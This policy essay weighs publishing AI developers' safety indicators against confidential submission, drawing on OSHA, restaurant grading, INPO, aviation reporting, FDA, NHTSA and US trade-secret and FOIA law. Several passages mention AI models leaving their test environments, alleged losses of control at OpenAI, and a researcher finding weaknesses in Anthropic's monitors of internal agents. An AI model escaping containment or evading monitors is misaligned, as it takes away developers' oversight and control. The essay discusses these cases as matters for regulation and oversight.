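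*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used OSHA's penalty cutoff for issuing press releases as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA publicised only the larger penalty. Any later difference between their neighbours is therefore probably due to the publicity. After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations (American Economic Association, *Regulation by shaming*, 2020). The reduction was about 36% within ten kilometres and around 30% within 50 (Insurance Journal, *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety*, 2020). Injuries also fell, so employers were doing more than preparing for inspections.

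Johnson (2020) calculated that OSHA would have to carry out 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft of the same paper put the number at 40 or more. The exact figure deserves little weight, but even 40 inspections is a lot for something as cheap as a press release.

Where unions were weak, workplaces didn't improve at all. Johnson's explanation is that workers need bargaining power to use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, or more pay for dangerous work. Johnson (2022) noted in later slides that the effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers. But it may not last, as Johnson (2014) found in an early draft that the effect faded the longer the policy had been running.

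Staff at AI developers would have to do what strong unions did in Johnson's results, with leverage that comes from being hard to replace. Their evidence would also be weaker. OSHA's press releases described violations that a government inspector had found, and readers need no training to see that a missing guardrail is dangerous. A quarterly figure that a developer calculates for itself has less authority and is harder to explain.

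### Better scores or safer kitchens?

Safety scores can rise without harm falling, and restaurant hygiene grades are a well-known case where it is hard to tell whether both happened. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Hygiene also began to affect sales, with an A bringing in about 5% more revenue than a B.

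Higher scores could have meant cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions and found that foodborne illness had fallen by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20% result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

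Ho and colleagues reproduced the 20% drop and showed why the grades probably did not cause it. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. It disappeared once they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected the statistical model.

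Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants there too. Johnson's study of press releases makes such a spillover plausible. But Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a spillover could not explain a decline that began about four years before the grades did.

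They did not re-examine the scores or the sales, so those findings stand. But hospital admissions were the evidence that better scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Without that evidence, some of the rise in scores could be due to generous marking. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho's earlier research found that publishing hygiene results led to grade inflation in San Diego and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently.

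The same doubt would apply to AI developers. The NRC can compare its indicators with inspection findings and counts of precursor events. If a developer's safeguard failure rate fell by half, outsiders would have no settled measure of actual misuse to compare it with.

### Improving the figure at the public's expense

New York and Pennsylvania introduced public report cards on heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) studied their effects in *Is More Information Better?*, using national data on patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Surgeons and hospitals became choosier about whom they treated. One benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases (NBER, *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*). But overall, treatment used more resources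 and patients did worse, especially the sicker ones. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Wisconsin's maternity wards improved under similar publicity, perhaps because a hospital can't easily turn away a woman in labour, whereas a surgeon can decline to operate on a risky heart patient. Publishing figures is probably safest where the organisation has little say over which cases count.

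AI developers have a lot of control over their own safety figures. A developer that had to publish its safeguard failure rate could lower it by hiring less skilled testers or using easier attacks. It could also make its model refuse most questions about biology. That would reduce actual failures, but scientists with harmless questions would be worse off, much as the sicker heart patients were.

Relabelling takes even less effort. When Hibbard and colleagues asked hospitals in the public report how their scores would improve, 15% said only through changes in how they coded their cases. A developer could do something similar by classifying a borderline event as minor.

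A known threshold makes such adjustments more tempting, because the company can see exactly how far it has to move the figure. OSHA told only its own staff the cutoff for a press release, so employers could not easily aim just below it. Nuclear operators know their thresholds, as the dispute over the Hatch power change showed, but the NRC has inspectors on site who can check how they count. AI developers have no resident inspectors and no agreed definition of an incident.

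Published figures can also draw effort away from whatever remains unpublished. Physician groups in another Wisconsin scheme improved on many published measures but had to choose which ones to act on, according to the Commonwealth Fund. If developers published only their safeguard failure rates, their safety teams would have a reason to put misuse ahead of risks from internal use.

Letting companies decide what to publish does not avoid these problems. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurant managers choose whether to receive a letter grade. Only some took one, and the choice did not follow quality in the way economic theory predicts, with good performers volunteering their figures so that readers can assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. An AI developer's silence would be just as hard to interpret as a restaurant's missing grade.

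### What have public ratings of AI companies achieved?

Outsiders already rate AI companies on safety, but they work mostly from documents and have no regular figures to use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, publishes an AI Safety Index with 33 indicators in six areas. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored only the safety frameworks of 12 companies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

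Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a lot by copying one another. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The field is young, which may excuse some of the low scores.

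Stelling and colleagues expect public ratings to encourage improvement, particularly when a company's reputation affects its hiring or its dealings with regulators, but they have found little sign of this so far. When they compared successive versions of companies' frameworks, they found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them vaguer without a clear justification. Publication let outsiders see these changes but did not prevent them. SB 53 now requires California's larger developers to explain material changes publicly.

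These ratings are also easy to misread as ratings of safety. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a written commitment, regardless of its quality or whether the company kept it, so a developer could raise its score by adding a few paragraphs. A later rise in scores could also reflect the new laws, and with no unrated developers for comparison, researchers would struggle to show that the ratings had caused it.

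Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argued that companies should publish more about their systems under clear public standards, with outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Like anyone still writing on this question, they had to reason by analogy, and they drew on consumer products and energy. Their pairing of publication with outside checks fits the evidence from OSHA, whose publicity was powerful partly because its own inspectors had found the violations.

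### Which of the six figures could outsiders use?

The six candidate indicators differ in how much outsiders could learn from them and in how easily a company could improve the figure without becoming safer.

| Indicator | Could the public use it? | An easy way to flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident count | Yes, with a shared definition, an adjustment for usage and a short account of each event | Class borderline events as minor |
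| Safeguard failure rate | Only if every developer faces the same tests | Use weaker tests, or refuse harmless questions too |
| Monitoring coverage | Yes, if the developer explains what it leaves out | Count a crude automated check as monitoring |
| Dangerous-capability results | Mainly researchers could | Put less effort into drawing out the model's abilities |
| Internal compute share | Hardly | Reclassify work between internal use and testing |
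| Expert review share | Partly, and staff could use it best | Approve changes without reading them closely |

The serious incident count is the indicator most like the disclosures that worked elsewhere. Anyone can understand that a model broke out of its test environment, as they can a missing guardrail, and a newspaper can write about it. The count alone would be a poor guide, because a developer that looks hard for incidents will find more of them, and in the first years a high number might be a good sign. The accounts of individual events would matter more, as they did when OpenAI and Hugging Face described the July 2026 break-in.

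Monitoring coverage has the advantage that higher is nearly always better. Readers can usefully compare 60% at one developer with 98% at another, provided that both count the same kinds of activity. The unmonitored 2% could still be the most dangerous part, such as the agents that work on training the next model, so developers would need to describe what they don't monitor as well as how much.

Publishing the share of training changes that human experts review would help a developer's own researchers hold their employer to that figure. Unlike most of the public, they could judge whether a share such as 70% is good, and they would know whether the reviews were genuine.

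Safeguard failure rates are the safety figures most likely to mislead. A developer with a 2% failure rate on hard attacks may have better protection than one with a 0.5% rate on easy attacks, yet any ranking by failure rate would place the first developer lower. Common tests would solve most of this problem, although developers would soon learn to prepare for them.

A dangerous-capability score measures what a model could do, without accounting for its safeguards. A developer with a very capable model and strong safeguards may pose less risk than one with a weaker model and no safeguards. Researchers can consider capability and safeguards together, but most headlines would not include both.

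Internal compute share is the indicator least useful to the public. A rise could mean either more risk or less, so even a well-informed reader would have to ask the developer what had changed. Investors might welcome the rise as a sign of progress.

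## Do companies report more candidly in confidence?

Supporters of confidential submission say it produces more honest information. Their argument assumes that people report more of their mistakes when the reports cannot embarrass them, that the recipient learns from the reports, and that the recipient then acts to prevent harm. If an agency collects frank reports but does nothing with them, the public loses access to the information without becoming safer.

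The best evidence for confidential reporting comes from nuclear power and aviation, and the best evidence against it from three US agencies that kept important safety data from the public, in one case for almost 20 years.

### Private grades for nuclear plants

US reactors receive public grades from the NRC and private ones from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the utilities founded in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

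INPO sends about 20 people to each site roughly every two years. A third are its own inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities just for that visit. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, reports that the team studies the plant's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks on site. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and judges things that a quarterly figure would not show, such as whether managers are self-critical. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin).

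The grades grew out of private assessments that INPO gave chief executives in 1983, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). By the time of the oil spill, INPO's president was gathering the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room once a year and revealing every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. About 40% of sites had a 1, and only 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. One nuclear executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

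Bad grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also cost utilities money, because their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges the plants with the best grades lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none has ever tried.

INPO built its reputation at Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO pressed the company with extra inspections and letters, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's plan for restarting, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. This took more than three years of private pressure and a regulator with the power to close the plant.

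The industry has improved. INPO reports that in the early 1980s the typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic scrams a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic scrams. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC was also tightening its rules after Three Mile Island. The National Commission concluded only that INPO "does appear to have helped". The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has complained that INPO and the NRC inspected some plants too gently, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO's visits also did not prevent a reactor vessel head from degrading at the Davis-Besse plant. In 2002 INPO attributed the degradation partly to a poor safety culture.

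INPO is weaker evidence for the candour argument than it first appears, because its inspectors see the plant for themselves, so its grades don't depend on what a utility chooses to admit. Confidentiality probably makes staff more willing to talk to the inspectors. But the pressure to improve comes from peers, directors and an insurer, who understand a bad grade and can make it unpleasant for the utility. The chief executives who see INPO's grades play a similar role to the strong unions that made OSHA's press releases effective.

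Members may not share INPO's reports outside their companies, and they avoid bringing them into lawsuits (campaigners have gone to court to obtain reports that the NRC held). But if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility hasn't reported it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out. INPO also collects operating data that the NRC uses in its public oversight process. The same utilities supply figures for publication and admit private inspectors, and the private visits have continued even though scram rates have been published since 2000.

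### Pilots who report their own errors

The case that confidential reporting produces candour is stronger in aviation. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send it accounts of near misses, hazards and their own errors. NASA says the system has collected more than 2 million reports. Wiles reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that the system was receiving about 100,000 a year by 2025.

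Reporting to the Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary. Analysts with long experience as pilots and controllers read the reports and remove anything that identifies the people involved. NASA runs the system, not the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence. The FAA's rules bar it from using the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The anonymised information then goes to the authorities and the public, according to the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

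The volume of reports is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes on these terms, although it cannot show how many would have done so without protection. Reviewing the reports also takes staff. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts were reviewing every report within three days, while the number of reports was at a record high and funding had been flat since 1997.

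The aviation reporting system publishes accounts without identifying the people who reported them, whereas a regulator that receives a company's figures in confidence must not release them. The system would also be hard to copy in AI. Hardly anyone could recognise one anonymous airline pilot among thousands, but an anonymous account of an AI agent escaping from a test would probably point to one of a handful of developers.

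### NASA's pilot survey

Because reporting is voluntary, the reporting system can't show how often a problem occurs. Reports may rise because there are more errors or just because people are more willing to report them. NASA tried to measure the rates with a separate $11.3 million survey. According to AIN (2007), an aviation news service, the survey ran from April 2001 to the end of 2004 and reached about 29,000 pilots, most of whom flew for airlines.

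The Associated Press spent 14 months trying to obtain the results of NASA's pilot survey under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA's final refusal cited the pilots' confidentiality and said that release could damage public confidence in the airlines and their "commercial welfare". The survey did not identify any airlines, however, according to AviationPros' *Pilots poll offers unsettling views on safety*. FlightGlobal argued that NASA had met its duty to the pilots by removing their identities, and that protecting airlines' business was not its job.

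After an outcry in October 2007, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned the wording and promised to release the data. He said the agency still had legal duties to protect pilots' confidentiality and the commercial information that companies had volunteered, according to SpaceNews. AIN's *NASA Releases Pilot Survey Results* (2008) reports that NASA released part of the survey in December, heavily redacted and without analysis, which made it hard to draw useful conclusions. One pilot had told the survey team that "pilots asleep on flight deck is a problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA releases partial results of pilot survey*.

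The National Research Council later found the survey too flawed to use in assessing the safety of air travel, SpaceNews reported. NASA's refusal to release the results was therefore partly defensible, since alarming and unreliable figures could have misled passengers. But NASA had refused mainly because of the airlines' interests, and outside statisticians could have found the flaws much sooner if the agency had published its methods and results when the survey ended.

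### Malfunctions that surgeons could not look up

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report injuries and malfunctions, and doctors can search those reports in a public database called MAUDE. In 2000 the FDA began letting some companies send certain reports to an internal database instead, according to Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. It did so because about 15 staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, and periodic spreadsheets would make new problems easier to spot. Deaths still had to appear in MAUDE. But the FDA stopped publishing its list of exempt devices, and the programme covered 108 devices over almost 20 years, according to the same article.

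In 2016 MAUDE, the FDA's public database, received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue. The FDA's internal database received nearly 10,000. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation, searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. The gap in MAUDE could mislead surgeons because they didn't know reports were missing. Christine Posin, a consultant and former device company manager, told Kaiser Health News that sales staff could print out the public reports and leave the rest unmentioned.

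Some people at the FDA did learn from the hidden reports. In a 2004 paper, FDA official Lori Brown counted more than 5,100 of them on staplers in the programme's first 28 months and called the number of publicly reported deaths a reason for concern. Yet Robert Califf, who later served as FDA commissioner, had never heard of the programme. The agency released all 5.7 million records only after the investigation, in June 2019. It also began reviewing stapler safety, and in 2021 it reclassified staplers to increase oversight.

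If secrecy had been making companies more candid, reports should have fallen when it ended. In 2017 the FDA revoked most of the exemptions that had let device makers report problems confidentially. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, publicly reported 1,000 problems with Covidien's staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. Its public reports on the staplers stayed low, so this evidence is inconclusive. But device makers had a legal duty to report, and for staples at least, that duty seems to have worked as well when reports were public as when they were confidential.

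### The General Motors ignition switch

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, requires carmakers to send it quarterly data that could reveal defects early. The data include counts of warranty claims and complaints, all claims of death or injury, and "field reports", in which employees or service centres describe a fault. NHTSA treats field reports as confidential but publishes the complaints that drivers send to it directly.

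From 2003 to 2013 General Motors (GM) filed about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on cars that it later recalled, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). The ignition switch in these cars could slip out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. In March 2005 GM passed on an account from an employee whose car had stalled on a highway when the employee's knee hit the key holder, and filed it under "Engine and Engine Cooling".

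In early 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash searched NHTSA's public website, found five complaints about switches turning off in the same model, and concluded that the switch had probably stopped the air bags from opening. GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA, where two staff members reviewed it without noting the link. GM announced the recall in February 2014. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

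Confidentiality did not make carmakers' reports careful or complete. NHTSA gave companies 24 codes for vehicles with more than 15,000 components and little advice on how to use them. Some companies wrote "strange odor" instead of "fire". One left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, and the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted it in 2014. NHTSA could have inspected companies' records but never had, and the director of its defects office said it relied on an "honor system". After the inspector general's audit, NHTSA agreed to carry out all 17 recommendations, according to Automotive Fleet's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*.

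Publishing the complaints did not protect the drivers either. NHTSA had been receiving complaints that described the fault in detail since 2003, but the recall still took 11 years. However, the trooper, who had evidence from the crash that other readers lacked, could make the connection only because the complaints were public.

### Accounts of mistakes and counts of events

Most of the disagreement over candour comes from treating voluntary accounts of error and required counts as the same thing. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and corrects in time may be the only person who knows, so a promise of confidentiality does a lot to get the error reported. A reactor scram, or rapid shutdown, leaves a control-room record that an NRC inspector can check. An operator that left one out would be falsifying a report, which is much riskier than the pilot's silence, so confidentiality would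 do very little to make its reports more honest.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed to protect from disclosure any safety information that the aviation industry provides voluntarily, arguing that this would encourage sharing (FAA, 2025).

But a required count needs a fixed definition. The NHTSA codes left so much to the carmakers' judgement that the agency's investigators found the combined figures of little use. Some counts also depend on staff being willing to speak up. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in April 2010, a survey commissioned by Transocean, the rig's owner, found that 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Confidential filing with a regulator would not have helped those colleagues, who feared their own managers. Whistleblower protection addresses that fear directly, whether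 or not the company's figures are public.

Frontier AI developers have begun to share some information in confidence. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information on weaknesses in their models, threats to those models and dangerous capabilities. The participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that such sharing soon loses its value if companies fear that it will lead to penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors. It favours mandatory reporting for precisely defined incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and other early warning signs.

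That division is reasonable for the accounts themselves but less convincing for the number of near misses, which developers could count under a fixed definition, such as each time a model leaves its test environment without permission. An industry body also has an interest in keeping mandatory reports narrow. The Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security but gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies have been candid with one another.

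The Forum's exchange also lacks the features that gave INPO its influence. It does not grade its members, no insurer sets premiums by what they share, and no regulator can close a developer that ignores its peers. California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk have even fewer readers. They could end up like the FDA's spreadsheets, which were accurate enough but known to few people and rarely acted on. The Wisconsin hospitals that learned of poor results through a private report also did much less about them than the hospitals in the public report.

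### How much candour do the six indicators need?

Three of the six AI indicators come mainly from records that a developer already has or could easily keep. Internal compute share comes from logs of which models used which chips. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting a version of it as an average over the previous month. Monitoring coverage comes from comparing logs of agents' activity with logs of what the monitors checked. Expert review share comes from the system that records who approved each change. The accuracy of these figures doesn't depend on anyone admitting a problem, so the candour argument gives little reason to keep them confidential, though there may be commercial reasons.

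Companies would still find some risk indicators embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues expect that admitting to the use of highly autonomous models or limited human oversight could attract scrutiny from the public or regulators. They propose publishing only general summaries and giving the details to trusted outsiders, but they concede that this cannot stop a regulator from finding a practice worrying. A developer with a worrying practice therefore has a reason to hide it from the regulator too, and only checks on the underlying records would prevent that.

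One part of expert review share does depend on candour. The records show that someone approved a change, but only the reviewer knows whether they read it. An anonymous staff survey with the combined results published might show how often people approve changes they haven't read, though it would have to be better designed than NASA's.

Developers should have to count every serious incident that meets a fixed definition, but some confidentiality would help when they explain what went wrong. The explanation depends on engineers who may have made the mistake, and they will probably write more freely if their names stay out of it. An investigation brought to light more than 80 alleged losses of control at OpenAI, although California already had a confidential reporting channel. A broader legal definition of an incident would probably have produced that number sooner than a stronger promise of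 secrecy would have.

Safeguard failure rates and dangerous-capability results depend on how hard a developer looks, and they are where the candour argument is strongest.

### Would a duty to publish stop developers from looking?

If a developer has to publish its safeguard failure rate, thorough testing can lead to bad press, and the easiest way to avoid that is to test less. Litigants can also use written evidence of a problem against a company in court, which is presumably one reason nuclear utilities try to keep reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) out of lawsuits.

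The usual reply is that the law can require developers to measure as well as publish, so they cannot keep a figure low by not measuring. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report scores on standard tests of AI research ability after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The NRC's indicator for participation in emergency drills serves a similar purpose.

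This reply works well for standard tests, as long as someone checks that the developer ran them properly. Without inspections, one carmaker left out 1,700 claims despite having a duty to report.

Mandatory publication works less well for open-ended searches for weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Nobody could have put those weaknesses on a list of required tests. Anthropic did not have to let Rein in, and companies might be slower to invite such work if they had to publish every result immediately.

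A workable rule would therefore require developers to run a standard set of tests and publish the results, but let them keep the findings of extra, voluntary searches confidential at first. They would still have to tell the regulator about any serious weakness, just as INPO must make sure the NRC hears about a plant that has broken the rules.

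## What legal grounds does a company have for keeping an indicator private?

Few of the six candidate indicators are trade secrets, but a company can often keep a figure private without proving that it is a trade secret. A US federal agency can usually refuse to release information that a company normally keeps private and shared with the agency in confidence. A company can also argue that a duty to publish violates its right to free speech, as Elon Musk's AI company xAI is now arguing against California.

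### What makes a figure a trade secret?

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) summarises the similar tests that US federal law and California law use for trade secrets. Under both, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable because it is kept from people who could profit from it. Federal law also excludes anything that others could readily work out by legitimate means.

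A company cannot keep an indicator private just because disclosure would embarrass it. A carmaker whose brakes fail will lose customers when the public finds out, but its rivals learn nothing that helps them build a better car. In public-records cases, federal judges counted the harm a company suffers when competitors use its information, but not the harm from bad publicity. They rejected an argument similar to one the carmaker might make, that rivals would profit by advertising the failures.

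Internal compute share has the strongest claim to confidentiality of the six indicators. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of how a developer divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy and alert competitors to a new training run well before the model's release. Competitors might speed up their own work in response. The claim weakens with time, because a figure from before a model's release has little value to rivals once they can use the model.

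| Indicator | What a rival could do with the figure | Trade-secret claim |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident count | Little, apart from advertising it | Weak |
| Safeguard failure rate | Little, without the design of the safeguards | Weak |
| Monitoring coverage | Little, without the design of the monitors | Weak |
| Dangerous-capability results | Judge how strong an unreleased model is | Plausible before release, weak afterwards |
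| Internal compute share | Infer research strategy or spot a new training run | Strong, but fades with time |
| Expert review share | Estimate how much of its research the developer has automated | Arguable |

The details behind an indicator may qualify for legal protection even when the indicator itself does not. For example, a developer may have spent months designing the filter that blocks dangerous requests, and a rival could copy the design if it were published. The safeguard failure rate doesn't reveal that design, so a regulator could publish the rate and keep the design confidential.

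The legal case for keeping expert review share private is less clear. If the published figure fell from 90% to 40% in a year, rivals would learn that the developer now trusts its models with much of the work, but not how it reached that point.

Companies weaken their claims to secrecy when they publish flattering figures. Anthropic has disclosed that staff who used its Mythos Preview model became four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues. A developer that publishes such a figure can no longer call it a secret, and would have trouble justifying secrecy for the next figure in the series.

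### What happens once a federal agency holds the figure?

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records. Exemption 4, one of nine, lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" that it obtained from someone outside the government. In FOIA cases, the federal appeals court in Washington reads "trade secret" narrowly, as something used in making a product, such as a formula or process. Protection for most safety figures would therefore depend on the second part of the exemption, and on what "confidential" means.

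From 1974, courts mostly asked whether releasing the information would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. A dispute over nuclear safety then changed the test for information that companies volunteer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body that grades plants privately, had given the NRC reports on significant events at reactors on condition that the NRC not release them without INPO's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports, and the NRC refused.

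In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency. The court kept the 1974 test for information that companies must provide, but held that volunteered information is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The majority treated INPO's reports as volunteered because the NRC had not compelled INPO to hand them over, although it could have. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in dissent that judges would no longer check whether a company's custom of secrecy was reasonable.

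AI developers already volunteer information to federal officials. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, examine non-public versions of their safeguards. Under *Critical Mass*, information they volunteer is confidential if they normally keep it private. An agency that could require a figure but lets a company volunteer it may therefore be giving up the public's access to it.

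The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received every year through food stamps, a federal programme that helps poorer households buy food. Lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because they found that disclosure would not cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and reversed the decision. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

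An AI incident count that fails as a trade secret could therefore still be confidential in an agency's files if the developer had never published it and the agency had promised not to. But the information must also be commercial, and court rulings leave it unclear whether safety records qualify. In 1987, in an earlier round of the INPO case, the appeals court treated the reports as commercial because news of safety problems could affect the utilities' fortunes. In 2023, in a case about the suppliers of execution drugs, the same court held that commercial consequences are not enough to make information commercial. A bare count of incidents seems closer to the second case, but a detailed account of how a developer's systems failed would probably be commercial.

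Since 2016, to withhold information, an agency must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. This requirement restores some of the old harm test, but is probably easier for a developer to meet.

The regulator's promise may matter more than any of these points. If the regulator states on the filing form that it will publish the figure, the company can hardly argue that it relied on an assurance of privacy. If the regulator instead promises to keep the figure secret, the public will have little chance of obtaining it later, even if releasing it would be harmless.

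FOIA does not apply to state agencies, so it does not cover what developers file with California under SB 53. If the state shared one of those filings with a federal agency, FOIA would apply to the federal copy.

### Breaking a promise of secrecy

A government that publishes information it promised to keep confidential may have to compensate the company that submitted it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered safety data that pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they could sell their products. Congress had changed the confidentiality rules over time, so the result depended on when Monsanto had submitted each set of data.

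From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed that the EPA would keep data confidential if the company submitting them marked them as trade secrets. The Court held that trade secrets are property, and that publishing data from those years would be a "taking", for which the Constitution requires compensation. Monsanto could seek payment, but it could not stop the government from using the data. It had no claim for data submitted after September 1978, because the law then explicitly allowed disclosure and the company had knowingly accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products.

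For AI, this favours deciding early which figures the public will eventually see. A legislature takes little legal risk if it announces in advance that it will publish internal compute share after two years. If it promises permanent secrecy and changes its mind after an accident, it may owe compensation for the figures it already holds, at least if they are trade secrets. An incident count that fails the trade-secret test is probably not property, so a government could publish it with less risk of owing compensation, even if doing so would make companies less likely to trust it again.

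Advance notice that the government may publish a company's information does not always defeat the company's claim to keep it private. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. The recipes were plainly trade secrets, and the state offered the companies little in return.

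A recent Oregon case is more favourable to governments. The state makes drug companies report the costs, revenue and prices behind large price rises, and puts the reports online. It withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judges Koh and Bea both concluded that this exception was not an unconstitutional taking on its face. Bea reasoned that companies could not reasonably have expected absolute protection, because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a similar exception.

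The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and decide, among other questions, whether companies in "highly regulated" industries have no reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*). On 22 June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's views (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). AI developers worked for years with almost no rules of this kind, so they could argue that they had a stronger expectation than drug companies of keeping secret anything they created before 2026.

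### Can a government force a company to publish at all?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals from being forced to speak. Courts test disclosure laws at different levels of strictness, and much of the litigation is over which level applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny, which usually applies to commercial speech, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

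Confidential submission is legally safer for a government than publication. In the Oregon case, Koh's majority upheld the drug-price reports under intermediate scrutiny. According to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, the decision reserves strict scrutiny for government reports that force a company to make a political or ideological statement. The same court, the Ninth Circuit, had found in 2024 that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media platforms report how they define hate speech and disinformation, and how much content they flag as such, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. A requirement to report AI incident counts is easier to defend legally if the definition is something like "a model left its test environment without permission", because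 a developer can apply it without taking sides in a political dispute.

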